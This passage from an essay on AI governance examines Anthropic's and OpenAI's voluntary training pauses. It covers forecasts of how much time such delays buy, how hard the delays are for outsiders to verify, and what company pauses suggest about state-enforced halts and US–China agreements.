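Eli Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, who forecast AI progress, estimated how much time these measures would gain. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), they calculate that a six-week delay in pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though they think this estimate is slightly too low. AI researchers would keep working during the delay, so the later run could presumably use what they learned in the meantime.

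The waiting periods do more in their model, because they slow the use of AI to build better AI. If Anthropic kept to a 14-day wait throughout, this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days for everyone would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These figures are medians of very wide ranges, from a model of events that have not happened.

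Security is a separate benefit, since no other safeguard would apply to a stolen model. But outsiders have few ways to check the delay. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and moved on to later stages, as it would have done anyway. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* observes that nobody outside the company saw the original start date and that Anthropic alone will decide when the work is good enough.

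Even so, the delay was probably real. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October filing for a stock market listing, where a false statement could bring legal trouble. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reports that the company warned investors such pauses could postpone revenue and leave it behind its competitors.

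### What a company's pause can show about a state's

The completed pauses show that a single company can stop some of its most valuable work and restart within weeks without losing its staff or equipment. It can also learn a good deal while it waits. Judged by option value, OpenAI's 11-day pause went well, because the company used it to find flaws it had not known about. No agency gained new powers, and other companies remained free to continue.

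That freedom also limits the benefit. If one company pauses and its rivals don't, a rival may build the most advanced AI just as soon. Amodei says that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A company that pauses for long therefore loses its lead, which gives it a strong reason to restart even if the danger hasn't passed. The greater danger with a voluntary pause is that it will end too soon, rather than last too long.

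OpenAI lost money and time during its own pause, so it had a strong reason to resume. A regulator that stopped OpenAI would lose neither. People might blame the regulator for an accident, but they would seldom notice an invention that never appeared. OpenAI's quick restart is therefore almost no evidence that a government would give up a similar power. The airline board and the supersonic ban are much better evidence, though neither involved a danger on this scale.

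The pauses also don't show whether a state could enforce a halt. The state would have to stop companies that wanted to continue, detect secret training and defend its decisions in court. Amodei wants legislation because one company that ignored voluntary standards could endanger everyone. Under his proposal, a qualified agency could make the waiting period substantially longer than 90 days, and regulators could block the training of models they judged too dangerous. Safety work would be exempt from the wait, so useful experiments could continue. But the power to keep extending the wait could turn it into a ban, so a dynamist would want that power to require regular renewal by legislators.

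Amodei and Lifland disagree about how much restraint is enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believes that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that companies can build it safely. Lifland and his colleagues think that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China. They want the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious about an agreement.

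Neither company's experience can settle this, because no rival government had to decide whether to trust it. MacAskill thinks the United States and China could build that trust in small steps, starting with actions each can see the other take. One country might promise to build only a certain number of power stations a year, keep the promise, and wait for the other to do the same. If either cheated, the other could easily leave the agreement. Such an agreement would slow progress that depends on new factories and power stations much more than progress from better software on existing computers.
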